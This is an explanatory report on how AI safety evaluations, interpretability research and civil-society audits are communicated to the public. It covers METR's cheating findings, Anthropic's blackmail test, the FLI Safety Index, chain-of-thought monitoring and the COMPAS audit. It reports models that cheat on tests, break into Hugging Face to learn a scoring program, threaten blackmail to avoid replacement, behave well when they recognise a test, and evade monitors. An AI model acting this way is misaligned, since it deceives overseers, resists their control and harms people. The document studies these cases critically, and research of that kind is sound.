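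The cheating turned out to matter more than the time horizon. Within three weeks, GPT-5.6 Sol was among the models that broke into Hugging Face, apparently to learn how another evaluation's scoring program worked. METR had found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was overt and that OpenAI had detected and reported it. That looks less reassuring now, because OpenAI missed or did not act on several warning signs before the break-in.

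### The model that threatened blackmail

In May 2025 Anthropic published a test of its new model, Claude Opus 4, with a result that could attract attention without a statistic. The model acted as an assistant at an invented company and had access to company emails showing that an engineer was about to replace it with another system and was having an affair. In many runs the model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the replacement. The following month Anthropic published a larger study of 16 models, in which models from several other companies also made such threats.

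The researchers had designed the situation so that the model could either accept its replacement or use what it knew about the engineer's affair. Claude Opus 4 strongly preferred milder options, such as writing to managers to ask them to reconsider, when they were available. The engineer was fictional, and the two facts the model needed were close together in a small set of emails. Anthropic explained these conditions itself and said it had not seen such behaviour in real use.

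The press often put the threat in the headline and the test conditions further down. The BBC's headline was that an AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed, although the BBC explained in the article that the model had only two choices. The word "resorts" makes the behaviour sound like a habit that could be expected whenever an office replaces its chatbot.

By July 2026, descriptions of the test conditions had become even shorter. That month, the computer scientist Stuart Russell told a UN conference in Geneva, "These systems are blackmailing, deceiving, launching nuclear weapons in tests," according to a post by PauseAI's Maxime Fournes quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The sentence is accurate, but only the words "in tests" indicate that nobody was blackmailed, and people repeating it could easily leave them out.

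In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht argues that publicity encourages evaluations that show a model can behave dangerously. A model that does so in 1% of runs makes almost as good a headline as one that does so in 50%, so evaluators get little public reward for measuring the rate carefully. Developers can also benefit from frightening results, because the ability to scheme makes a model look clever. Leicht compares such findings to the drawing that looks like either a rabbit or a duck, because people who already worry about AI notice what the model did, while sceptics notice that somebody set it up to do it.

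In July 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, made a more scientific criticism. *Lessons from a Chimp*, by Christopher Summerfield and his colleagues, compared research on AI "scheming" (secretly pursuing goals that developers did not intend) with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe once signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. Some people thought she had invented a word for it, but she may have been naming two things she could see. Recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, later showed that many of his signs copied or followed his teachers'.

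Summerfield and his colleagues think that research on scheming risks repeating the mistakes of that period because it relies too much on striking anecdotes, describes systems too readily in human terms, and lacks a clear theory of what would count as scheming. They want more controlled experiments and more careful language, but they do not say the risk is imaginary. Their point about language also applies to journalism. METR gives "cheating" a technical definition, but Transformer also describes GPT-5.6 Sol as clumsy and brazen, words normally used for people.

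There are good replies to this criticism. An anecdote can show that something is possible, and when a system has millions of users, even a rare behaviour may be worth knowing about. The larger blackmail study was also more than an anecdote, because the researchers ran the scenario many times and included versions in which the model faced no replacement and no conflict over its goals, where threats almost disappeared. Claude Opus 4 also made the threat much more often when it treated the situation as real in its written reasoning than when it treated it as a test, so it was probably not just playing along with obvious fiction. Leicht, who is critical of dramatic evaluations, accepts that people give models bad instructions in ordinary use too, and that a model should not be in wide use if one bad prompt can lead it to behave dangerously.

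None of these replies shows how often the public should expect such behaviour at work. OpenAI has tried to measure that through deployment simulation, in which a new model replies to real requests that people made to an older one. According to Transformer, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to in about 0.25% of coding tasks taken from OpenAI's own employees. A company that gave the model 2,000 similar tasks a week could expect about five such incidents. This is much better evidence about ordinary use than the blackmail test, but it makes a less dramatic story.

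### Grades for companies

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) presents its results without mathematics, grading nine companies on the A+ to F scale used in American schools. The index appears twice a year, and its fourth and latest edition came out in July 2026. In a two-page summary, the institute says it wants the index to create "reputational pressure" because competition may otherwise reward profits over safety.

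The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains:

- risk assessment
- current harms
- safety frameworks, the companies' published plans for managing dangerous models
- existential safety
- governance and accountability
- information sharing

Some indicators use technical results, such as safety benchmark scores, while others cover topics such as whistleblower protection. Most of the evidence was already public. The institute also sent the companies a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered.

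Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew. The institute let each reviewer decide how to weight the indicators within a domain. It averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Meta got a D+, two Chinese companies got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

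These letter grades are less reliable than they look. A B- is worth 2.7 and a C+ is worth 2.3, and the institute seems to round scores down. Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04 points, and OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02. If the institute had rounded to the nearest grade, Anthropic would have received a B-, and the headline of eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) would have been wrong. OpenAI's fall from a C+ in the previous edition is even less informative, because the institute had added a reviewer and two indicators, one on military use. Large gaps, such as the one between Anthropic and xAI, would probably remain after small changes in method.

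The grades also depend on who the reviewers are. They include Russell; David Krueger, who initiated a well-known public statement on the risk of extinction; and Sneha Revanur, who runs the advocacy group Encode. Axios noted that several of them have serious concerns about advanced AI. That doesn't make them wrong, and people who know enough to judge an existential safety plan have usually formed an opinion. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the panel agreed or whether a few harsh reviewers lowered the average.

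Two indicators also measure cooperation with the institute. One records whether a company answered the survey, and the other records whether it endorsed the October 2025 statement against superintelligence, which the institute organised. These are only two of the ten indicators for information sharing, and outsiders can't tell how much they counted because the weights aren't fixed. Still, readers who take the grade as a measure of safety might be surprised that it partly depends on agreement with a campaign.

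Within the limits of the public record, a grade can show whether a company publishes its plans, lets outsiders test its models and keeps its promises, but not whether a model is safe. The institute says it can't check the companies' official reports, so it has to assume they are truthful. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises developers who publish their models' weights, because those developers' customers add their own safety controls.

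A single C for Google DeepMind would not help anyone choose between its models. Another scorecard, by the AI safety start-up Gray Swan, rates models individually. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the hardest model to manipulate with hidden instructions, which worked on it 2.3% of the time. But Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gamed its tests in 62.8% of cases, compared with 0.8% for the best model.

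Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the Index was already affecting companies' internal discussions and that more than half of the companies had answered the survey. He may be right, but outsiders can't observe those discussions. The survey is weak evidence for his claim, because xAI, which had answered it in earlier editions, did not this time.

### Google's missing report

On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then arguably the most capable model available, without publishing its safety tests. Google had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul the year before. These are voluntary promises to assess the risks of frontier models before deployment, report on them publicly, and say whether outsiders such as governments took part in the testing.

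Journalists noticed the problem before campaigners did much with it. On 2 April, Google told Fortune (2025) that it had tested the model before release and would publish a report. A day later, a Google manager told TechCrunch that the model was still "experimental", although Google had already offered it to all its free users. The company published a model card, a document that describes a model and its testing, 22 days after the release. The card was six pages long according to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, and eight according to TIME. It contained little about safety. On 28 April, Google published a 17-page document with the results of specific tests. It mentioned outside testers but didn't name them.

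PauseAI turned this into a campaign. The group's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* sets out a timeline and compares it with two of the commitments. It claims that Google violated the spirit of its promise to assess risks before deployment, and openly broke its promise to explain the role of governments by refusing to answer reporters' questions about it. At the end of June, the group protested outside Google DeepMind's London office. Its members also wrote to their MPs, and on 29 August PauseAI UK published an open letter signed by 60 British parliamentarians.

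The letter made the complaint easy for non-specialists to support, because they only had to agree that a company should do what it had promised. They did not have to understand the tests or believe in existential risk. Signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford. Croft asked TIME's readers to imagine a car maker that released a vehicle and waited for customers to report brake failures.

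The accusation that Google broke its promise to report publicly is weaker than the complaint about outside testers. The promise, as the press quoted it, had no deadline, so Google could argue that it had been slow without breaking its word. The letter asked Google to commit to a timetable and to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, which would have ruled out that argument. On outside testing, PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* describes what experts found in March more loosely, as "No external evaluation". Readers could take that to mean nobody outside Google had tested the model, when the evidence then showed only that Google had published nothing about any such testing.

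Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments. It also told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute, but only after the release. It had not told reporters this in April. It named three other outside testers: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. The campaign thus obtained the information Google had promised, five months late, and the answer about the government's testing was in some ways worse than the original complaint. Neither Nolan nor TIME reported that Google had promised a timetable for future models.

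Other companies were late too. OpenAI had published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after release, and by the end of August xAI had published none for Grok 4, which came out in July. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, said the group focused on Google because DeepMind was nearby. That was sensible campaigning, but it may have led some people to think Google was the worst offender.

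Miller concluded that voluntary commitments were "just not working" and called for regulation. By February 2026 the demand had changed again. PauseAI (2026) reported that more than 300 people had marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta to ask the heads of AI companies to publicly support a pause. In July, the AI Safety Index found that four leading companies, including Google DeepMind, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger levels. Campaigners who cite broken promises may therefore have fewer promises to cite, or vaguer ones.

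### Attention, accuracy and demands

Nobody has counted the coverage of these four cases in a comparable way, so the table is a judgement based on the evidence above.

| | Attention | Main threat to accuracy | Demand it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time horizon** | Steady among specialists, limited elsewhere | One figure hides the scoring rule and the uncertainty | Unclear; perhaps closer monitoring or slower development |
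| **Blackmail test** | Wide and long-lasting | The test conditions disappear in retelling | A halt to development, or better training, depending on who is speaking |
| **AI Safety Index** | Renewed with each edition | A letter suggests that someone has measured safety | Specific improvements by each company |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | National press and parliament | "Not published" becomes "not tested" | Reports on a fixed timetable, with named testers |

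The blackmail test probably reached the most people, but it gave them the least idea of what to do. Someone who hears about it might want companies to stop building such models, or might decide that a model's behaviour in a fictional office is nothing to worry about. The Gemini case involved no frightening behaviour, and the documents Google eventually published described the model as not yet dangerous. Yet the case produced the clearest demand, and anyone could check the most important facts by comparing dates.

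Leicht thinks alarming results with no consequences also do lasting damage, because people will learn to ignore such findings if companies release the models anyway and nothing terrible happens. He wants evaluations to end with a recommendation, anywhere from "don't release this at all" to release without limits. He wrote when OpenAI's o1 was new, and governments have since become more willing to intervene. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the request of the American government, which wanted time to assess the model's capabilities. OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July, about two weeks after METR's post.

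### Audit cards

The missing conditions might survive more often if evaluators always put them in the same place. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard summary of a test's context, to go with the results or inside an existing model card. An audit card has six kinds of information, and evaluators should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and the limits of their findings. Applied to METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, a card might look like this:

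| Audit card entry | GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation |
|---|---|
| **Who** tested it | METR, an outside nonprofit |
| **What** they tested | Ability at software tasks, with less attention to alignment |
| **How** they tested it | METR's standard tasks, with cheating normally counted as failure |
| **Access** | The final model, a "railfree" version, and the raw text of the model's reasoning |
| **Integrity** (how testers were chosen and paid) | A confidentiality agreement; the post does not mention payment |
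| **Review** | OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post |

Evaluation reports often don't mention access or integrity. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025, giving each item 2 points for full reporting, 1 for minimal reporting and 0 for none. Descriptions of what the evaluators tested averaged 1.25, but access averaged 0.35 and integrity 0.15. Only seven reports mentioned access, three mentioned integrity, and none got full marks for either. The scores measure reporting, not the quality of the tests, so a careless evaluation could score well if its report described it candidly.

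A journalist without room for the whole card could fit its most important parts into a news item of about 40 words: "GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that testers could not say how capable it is. Their estimate was 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 if it counted as success. OpenAI approved the text before publication." This keeps the scoring rule and the company's role. It omits the confidence intervals and how much access the testers had to the model, which would matter more to another evaluator than to a general reader.

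Which entry from the card a reporter should keep depends on the test. For the blackmail study, it would be that the model had only two options, and for the AI Safety Index, that nobody had verified the companies' claims. The reporter would still have to choose, and an editor could still cut the sentence or a conference speaker could forget it. But the card would at least save the reporter from searching a hundred-page system card for the one condition that changes the story.

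Missing context about an evaluation sometimes becomes news. The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro was essentially that Google had not disclosed who had tested the model and whether they had access before its release, which an audit card would include. Reporters rarely have much reason to print such details, but they had one when Google refused to provide them.

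## How interpretability is explained to non-specialists

Interpretability is harder to campaign on than evaluation, only partly because there is no victim. An evaluation at least produces a score, but the main result of an interpretability study may be that a pattern inside a model becomes active when the model reads about bridges, which doesn't show that anyone has failed.

It is also hard to decide what a campaign for interpretability should ask for. When Google was late with its safety report, PauseAI could point to a promise and say how many days overdue the report was. A demand that companies understand their models can't be checked this way, because people haven't agreed how to measure understanding or how much would be enough. Without such a standard, campaigners couldn't tell whether a company that could explain 5% of what its model does was doing very well or very badly. Even a complete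 explanation would protect people only if someone used it to design a check, the developer ran the check, and its managers acted on a bad result.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, concedes much of this in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), the best-known public case for the research. He imagines that researchers have identified every concept inside a model, then asks, "So what?" He also argues that because nobody can see inside the models, it is hard to find firm evidence that they are dangerous, and therefore hard to rally support for dealing with the danger. He thinks it is too early for governments to require interpretability tests, since "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". He instead supports a rule requiring companies to disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release.

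### Finding a feature and turning it up

One method is fairly easy to explain: researchers find something inside a model, change it, and watch what the model does.

Individual concepts are hard to find inside a language model. At each stage of its calculation, the model's internal state is a long list of numbers, one for each artificial neuron. A few neurons respond to a single recognisable thing, but most respond to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas, because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers therefore look for combinations of neurons. They train a second network to rebuild the model's internal state from a large set of patterns, using only a few at a time. Each pattern is called a feature, and researchers name it after the text or pictures that make it active.

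In May 2024 Anthropic published a study of the millions of features it had found in Claude 3 Sonnet. UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic* (2024) lists some of them, including features for San Francisco, the chemist Rosalind Franklin, lithium and immunology. Another feature responded to mentions and photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge. When Anthropic's researchers fixed it at an artificially high value, Claude began to bring up the bridge in reply to almost anything.

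Anthropic then let the public try the altered model for 24 hours. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that the model, when asked how to spend $10, suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge. The programmer Simon Willison asked it for pet pelican names, and its first suggestion was Golden Gate. He called the demonstration "absurdly fun and weird" in his own post, also titled *Golden Gate Claude* (2024).

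The researchers had changed one pattern inside the model, without instructing it to pretend or retraining it on texts about bridges. This worked well as a public explanation because anyone could see the effect without knowing any mathematics.

But the demonstration could leave people thinking that a model has a labelled dial for everything, including one for deception that a responsible company would turn to zero. Anthropic wrote that it could adjust features related to deception and dangerous code, and that this might make models safer "with further research". In a later paper, *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues turned up features linked to refusing requests. The model refused more unsafe requests, but the further they turned the features up, the worse it did on tests of factual recall and reasoning, even though it wasn't refusing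 to answer those tests. An amateur attempt to copy the demonstration on a free model, described by dlouapre in *Eiffel Tower Llama*, proved harder than expected.

The list of known features is also incomplete. According to Amodei, researchers found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, which would mean they had found about 3%.

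### From a bridge to a spider

Two years later, researchers could follow a model through a small piece of reasoning. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a method they call the Jacobian lens. It estimates which words an internal state makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later on. For each layer, or stage of the calculation, the researchers compute

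J = average of (∂h_final / ∂h_layer)

Here h_layer is the list of numbers at that stage, and h_final is the list from which the model produces a word. The fraction measures how much a small change in h_layer would alter h_final. The researchers average over a thousand texts because a link between the two might be specific to one text. Applying J to the model's state at a given moment produces a ranked list of words that a person can read.

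Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives an example that works almost as well as the bridge example. When the researchers gave Claude the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it answered 8. The word "spider" was in neither the question nor the answer, but it appeared in the lens partway through. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6.

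In its basic form, the lens can only find concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, and the patterns it reads make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. Anthropic also published outside comments in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. Neel Nanda, one of the commentators, leads a Google DeepMind interpretability team and had reproduced the core results on another company's model. He called the paper fantastic and wanted to use the lens on Google's own models. But he expected many false positives, did not expect the lens to flag everything important, and said he would not be surprised if it was no help in any given investigation. He added that basically no existing interpretability technique is reliable enough to avoid these problems. His doubts are fairly easy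 to trust, since he praised the work and competes with the people who did it.

Some of the public discussion was about consciousness instead. The researchers had borrowed their central idea from a theory of human consciousness, and lawyers at the law firm Paul, Weiss called their podcast episode on the paper *Finding a Precondition for Consciousness?*. Anthropic said that the experiments did not show that Claude could feel anything, but also wrote in its summary that a word in the lens was "on its mind". This vivid description of a ranked list of words encourages people to ask what Claude is like rather than how often the list is wrong.

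### Black box, brain scan, lie detector

"Black box" is the oldest of the common comparisons. It correctly conveys that people can see a model's inputs and outputs without knowing why one led to the other. This is true even of the developers, as the headline of ZME Science's *We don't know how AI works* bluntly states.

A locked box, though, has contents that someone could show you, so a reader might conclude that the company has the key and won't use it. Companies do keep weights and records secret, but even someone who has a model's weights can't understand it just by reading the numbers. Amodei compares developing a model to growing a plant, because the developers choose the conditions but the resulting structure is as unfamiliar to them as to anyone else. A law that forced companies to release this material would help outside researchers, but it would not give the public an explanation.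 The box metaphor also suggests that a model is either fully understood or not understood at all, when researchers can follow the spider example and not much else.

Amodei prefers to compare interpretability to a brain scan. His long-run aim is an "MRI for AI" that would very probably find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, treat it with further training and scan it again, as a doctor does with a patient. In 2025 he said he would bet strongly on this being possible within five to ten years, and that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Judging by Nanda's comments, reliable detection was not close in mid-2026. Amodei also has a commercial interest in interpretability. He wrote that Anthropic hoped it would give the company a "unique advantage" with customers who need explanations.

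The comparison to a brain scan has some basis in the methods. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a standard way of reading a model's middle layers is essentially the same as one neuroscientists use on scans of brain activity. The comparison also rightly suggests that the resulting picture is incomplete. Researchers can do more with a model than with a patient, because they can record all of its activity and repeat an experiment exactly.

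A radiologist has seen scans of thousands of healthy brains, and surgeons and pathologists have confirmed what certain shadows mean. Interpretability researchers have no comparable collection of models known to be safe, and nobody knows what most dangerous tendencies would look like inside a model.

Scans can mislead experts as well. In 2009 neuroscientists reported that they had put a dead salmon in a scanner, shown it photographs of people, and found what looked like brain activity. Researchers test thousands of small regions in a scan. If they test 50,000 and accept a one in 1,000 risk of error for each, about 50 will seem active by chance. Neuroscientists can correct for this with better statistics. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that AI researchers have a deeper problem, because several explanations can fit the same record of a model's internal activity equally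 well.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two mistakes that a non-specialist looking at a scan could easily make. One is to assume that a model uses any information it contains. Scientists can detect what kind of object a person is looking at from activity in many parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will classify the object. The other mistake is to assume that if changing a part changes the behaviour, the part's function is to produce that behaviour. When scientists briefly silence one region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing is disrupted at once, but if they destroy the region permanently, the singing recovers. The sudden silencing had disturbed other regions that the song depended on. Turning up a feature in a model could have similar side effects, so the second mistake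 is a risk for every experiment like Golden Gate Claude.

A lie detector is an even more attractive comparison, because it gives a verdict. The comparison correctly conveys why researchers want to look inside a model. Amodei remarks that questioning a model about its honesty is a bit like asking someone whether he is a terrorist. But researchers need known examples of lies to test a detector, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that they don't have enough. A model's false statement could be a mistake or part of a role it is playing, rather than a lie.

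Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tried to get around this by using 13 models with hidden beliefs that he had verified from their written reasoning. When models lied because of instructions in a prompt, all four detectors he tested did better on more capable models. On the 13 models with hidden beliefs, the three detectors that relied on internal activity or word probabilities did much worse. The fourth, which read the models' written reasoning, still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because he had chosen beliefs that showed up in such reasoning.

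Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's success rates on lies and on honest statements. If a detector correctly classifies 82% of each, and 10 of a model's 1,000 answers are lies, it will catch about eight of the lies and wrongly flag about 178 of the 990 honest answers. More than 95% of the answers it flags will be honest. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes. Comparing these detectors to polygraphs may be more accurate than people intend, since polygraphs, which measure bodily signs of stress, also have a poor scientific reputation.

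### The right to an explanation

Civil society already supports a demand that sounds like a call for interpretability. Digital-rights groups want people to be able to find out why an automated system refused them a loan or a benefit. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions. With this demand, it is clear who was harmed, who is responsible and when the company has failed to answer.

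A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the check had used her data, and that just giving her the algorithm would not meet this requirement. The court suggested that telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough.

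A company can often give that kind of answer without interpretability. It can rerun the check with her income €200 higher and report that she would have passed. It could also replace a complicated model with a simple points system that any clerk can explain. Either might satisfy the customer and the court, but neither would reveal whether a frontier model has learned to cheat on tests. Some researchers cite the right as a reason to fund their field, as *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) does when it calls for "certifiable interpretability solutions". They are therefore relying on support from people who may want something else.

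Treating the two as the same could also hurt the customer. If a lender asked a chatbot to explain why it had refused her a loan and sent her the reply, the explanation could be fluent but wrong. Dehaene and Naccache, the neuroscientists among Anthropic's commentators, mention earlier research in which a language model's account of how it had done a sum had little to do with how it had reached the answer.

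The demands do overlap when someone needs to know whether the stated reason for a decision is the real one. Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess mortgage applications written in ordinary prose, and blames a refusal on low income. An investigator can't try every change of wording, but an interpretability tool might show that the applicant's neighbourhood had affected the result, and the investigator could then test that directly. Amodei says models' opacity already keeps them out of mortgage assessment, where the law requires explanations. A campaign for a right to accurate reasons could therefore give companies a motive to fund interpretability research, though less of a motive to fund the parts that concern deception.

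### Reasoning that people can read

Many current models work through a problem in writing before they answer or act. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, and a monitoring program can check it for signs of trouble. This isn't interpretability in the strict sense, because it doesn't examine the internal computation, but it addresses a similar public worry and is much easier to defend. When a model cheats, it sometimes writes "Let's hack" first, which non-specialists can understand without an expert to interpret it.

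In July 2025 about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, universities and the UK AI Security Institute published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025). They gave two reasons why monitoring a model's written reasoning works. On hard problems, most current models need the text as working memory, much as a person needs paper for long division. Models also tend to write down more than they need to, although a monitor can't rely on this.

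Korbak and his colleagues warned that developers could easily lose this advantage. More training that rewards only results may let the text drift from normal language. If developers reward reasoning that looks good, the text may stop reflecting how the model reaches its decisions. New designs may let a model reason in internal numbers, which some people call "neuralese". Korbak and his colleagues asked developers to measure how well people and programs can monitor the reasoning, publish the results, and consider them before training or releasing a model.

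This gives campaigners something to protect, which is simpler than asking for a science that doesn't exist yet. It also lets people compare successive models. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI based this finding largely on tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring. It also said that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety rules overall.

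Gizmodo summed up the story in a headline, *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, which went on to say that the new model made this much harder. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) tied the story to a named person by pointing out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the 2025 paper. The charge of hypocrisy is only partly fair. The paper recommended that companies publish bad results, and OpenAI did. It also allowed for developers to accept somewhat less readable reasoning in return for a large gain in safety. It is hard for outsiders to judge whether Astra gained enough safety to justify its less readable reasoning.

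Many specialists worried more about what would come next. Leaks suggested that Astra did part of its reasoning in internal loops. In *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several experts told Fortune that this did not necessarily make Astra itself harder to monitor, but that other companies might copy the technique and take it further. The blog post *What is neuralese?* urged journalists to investigate and readers to be open to protests and calls for regulation, a direct appeal of a kind that interpretability has rarely inspired.

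Campaigners need to be careful about demanding that companies show everyone their models' reasoning. Korbak and his colleagues considered this and declined to recommend it, because embarrassing sentences would put companies under pressure to train the reasoning to look safe, and such training might hide the evidence that monitors need. A better demand is for published measurements. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four, which cover how natural the text is, how faithful it is, how well monitors detect problems, and how much the text helps them. Its audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none of them disclosed all four. Some supporters have doubts about going further. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, by a writer who had worked on a paper about policy options, says that preserving readable reasoning now looked like "less of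 a clear win" than when the project began, partly because the policies might backfire.

### One finding in four versions

The blackmail test shows how an interpretability result changes as people retell it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model than the one in the famous version, never threatened blackmail in that scenario. But with the new lens, Anthropic's researchers found the words "fake" and "fictional" in its internal state before it had written anything. When they suppressed these and related patterns and reran the test, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test.

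The wordings below are invented.

| Version | Wording | What it adds | What it drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scientific result** | "When researchers suppressed internal patterns linked to 'fake' and 'fictional', Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes threatened blackmail in a test it had always passed." | The change the researchers made, and the comparison | Any obvious reason for most people to care |
| **Consumer right** | "Customers have a right to know whether an AI product behaves as well at work as it does in tests." | A person with a claim against a company | The artificial scenario, and the lack of any customer known to have suffered |
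| **Safety inspection** | "Inspectors should fail any model that behaves well only because it recognises the test." | An authority and a pass mark | The lens's false alarms, and the inside access that inspectors would need |
| **Warning** | "AI behaves itself only when it knows we're watching." | A motive, and a claim about all AI | "Sometimes", "partly", the suppressed patterns and the name of the model |

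The consumer version would suit groups that already campaign for explanations, but a company could satisfy it with a paragraph in a long safety document. The inspection version is the most useful for policy, but it is premature because an inspector with today's tools would sometimes fail a model after misinterpreting a pattern.

The warning would probably spread furthest, and it fits with how Claude Opus 4 behaved when it believed the scenario was real. But the zebra finches suggest that suppressing several patterns may instead have disturbed the model in ways unrelated to tests. Researchers can check for this by suppressing unrelated patterns of similar strength and seeing whether the threats still appear. A campaigner who wanted to convey the alarm without leaving out the conditions could write: "An AI passed a blackmail test, then sometimes failed it when researchers suppressed signs that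 it had recognised the test."

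## How civil society tests and audits AI systems itself

Campaigners who rely on a company's research can only argue about what the company chose to study and publish, so some groups test AI systems themselves. They have less access than the developer, but they can choose what to investigate. An influential early example began with a public records request.

### The COMPAS risk score

American courts use software to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. One product, Northpointe's COMPAS, uses 137 questions to score people from 1 to 10. In 2016 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica checked whether the scores treated Black and white defendants equally.

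ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how its reporters tested the algorithm. Florida's strong open-records laws let them get scores from the Broward County sheriff for all 18,610 people assessed there in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial and used names and dates of birth to match them to criminal records. A check of 400 cases found errors in about 4%. The reporters then counted how many people were arrested for a new crime within two years, and treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction of such an arrest.

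The table covers the 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants with enough follow-up. The first row is a calculation from ProPublica's counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Share scored 5 or more, among people not rearrested | 45% | 23% |
| Share scored below 5, among people rearrested | 28% | 48% |
| Share rearrested, among people scored 5 or more | 63% | 59% |

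ProPublica concentrated on the second and third rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly scored as risky. The opposite mistake was more common for white defendants. According to ProPublica's main story, Northpointe disputed the analysis and would not disclose its exact calculations, which it considered proprietary. In a longer reply that summer, the company relied on the kind of comparison in the last row. It considered the scores fair because a high score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest regardless of race.

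Both sides could be right because the two groups had different rearrest rates. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published the relation between the rows in 2017:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is a group's rearrest rate, and FPR, FNR and PPV are the second, third and fourth rows of the table. Suppose Northpointe had improved COMPAS so that, in both groups, 60% of people with high scores were rearrested and 60% of people who were rearrested had high scores. The first fraction is 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants, so COMPAS would still wrongly flag 42% of Black defendants who were not rearrested, compared with 26% of white defendants who were not. An imperfect score cannot make all three rows equal across groups whose rearrest rates differ.

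The mathematics doesn't determine which kind of fairness matters more. A defendant who will never offend again cares about the chance of being wrongly labelled high risk, while a judge wants a score of 7 to mean the same thing for everyone. Rearrest is also an imperfect measure of crime. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, the first row partly reflects that difference in policing.

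ProPublica's analysis also mistakenly included some rearrested people whom it could not have followed for a full two years, while leaving out similar people who were not rearrested. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that correcting this lowered the overall rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction would also change the first and last rows of the table, but it had little effect on the error rates central to ProPublica's argument. Outsiders could find the mistake because they had the data, but they did not have the same access to Northpointe's formula.

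### Testing ChatGPT as a teenager

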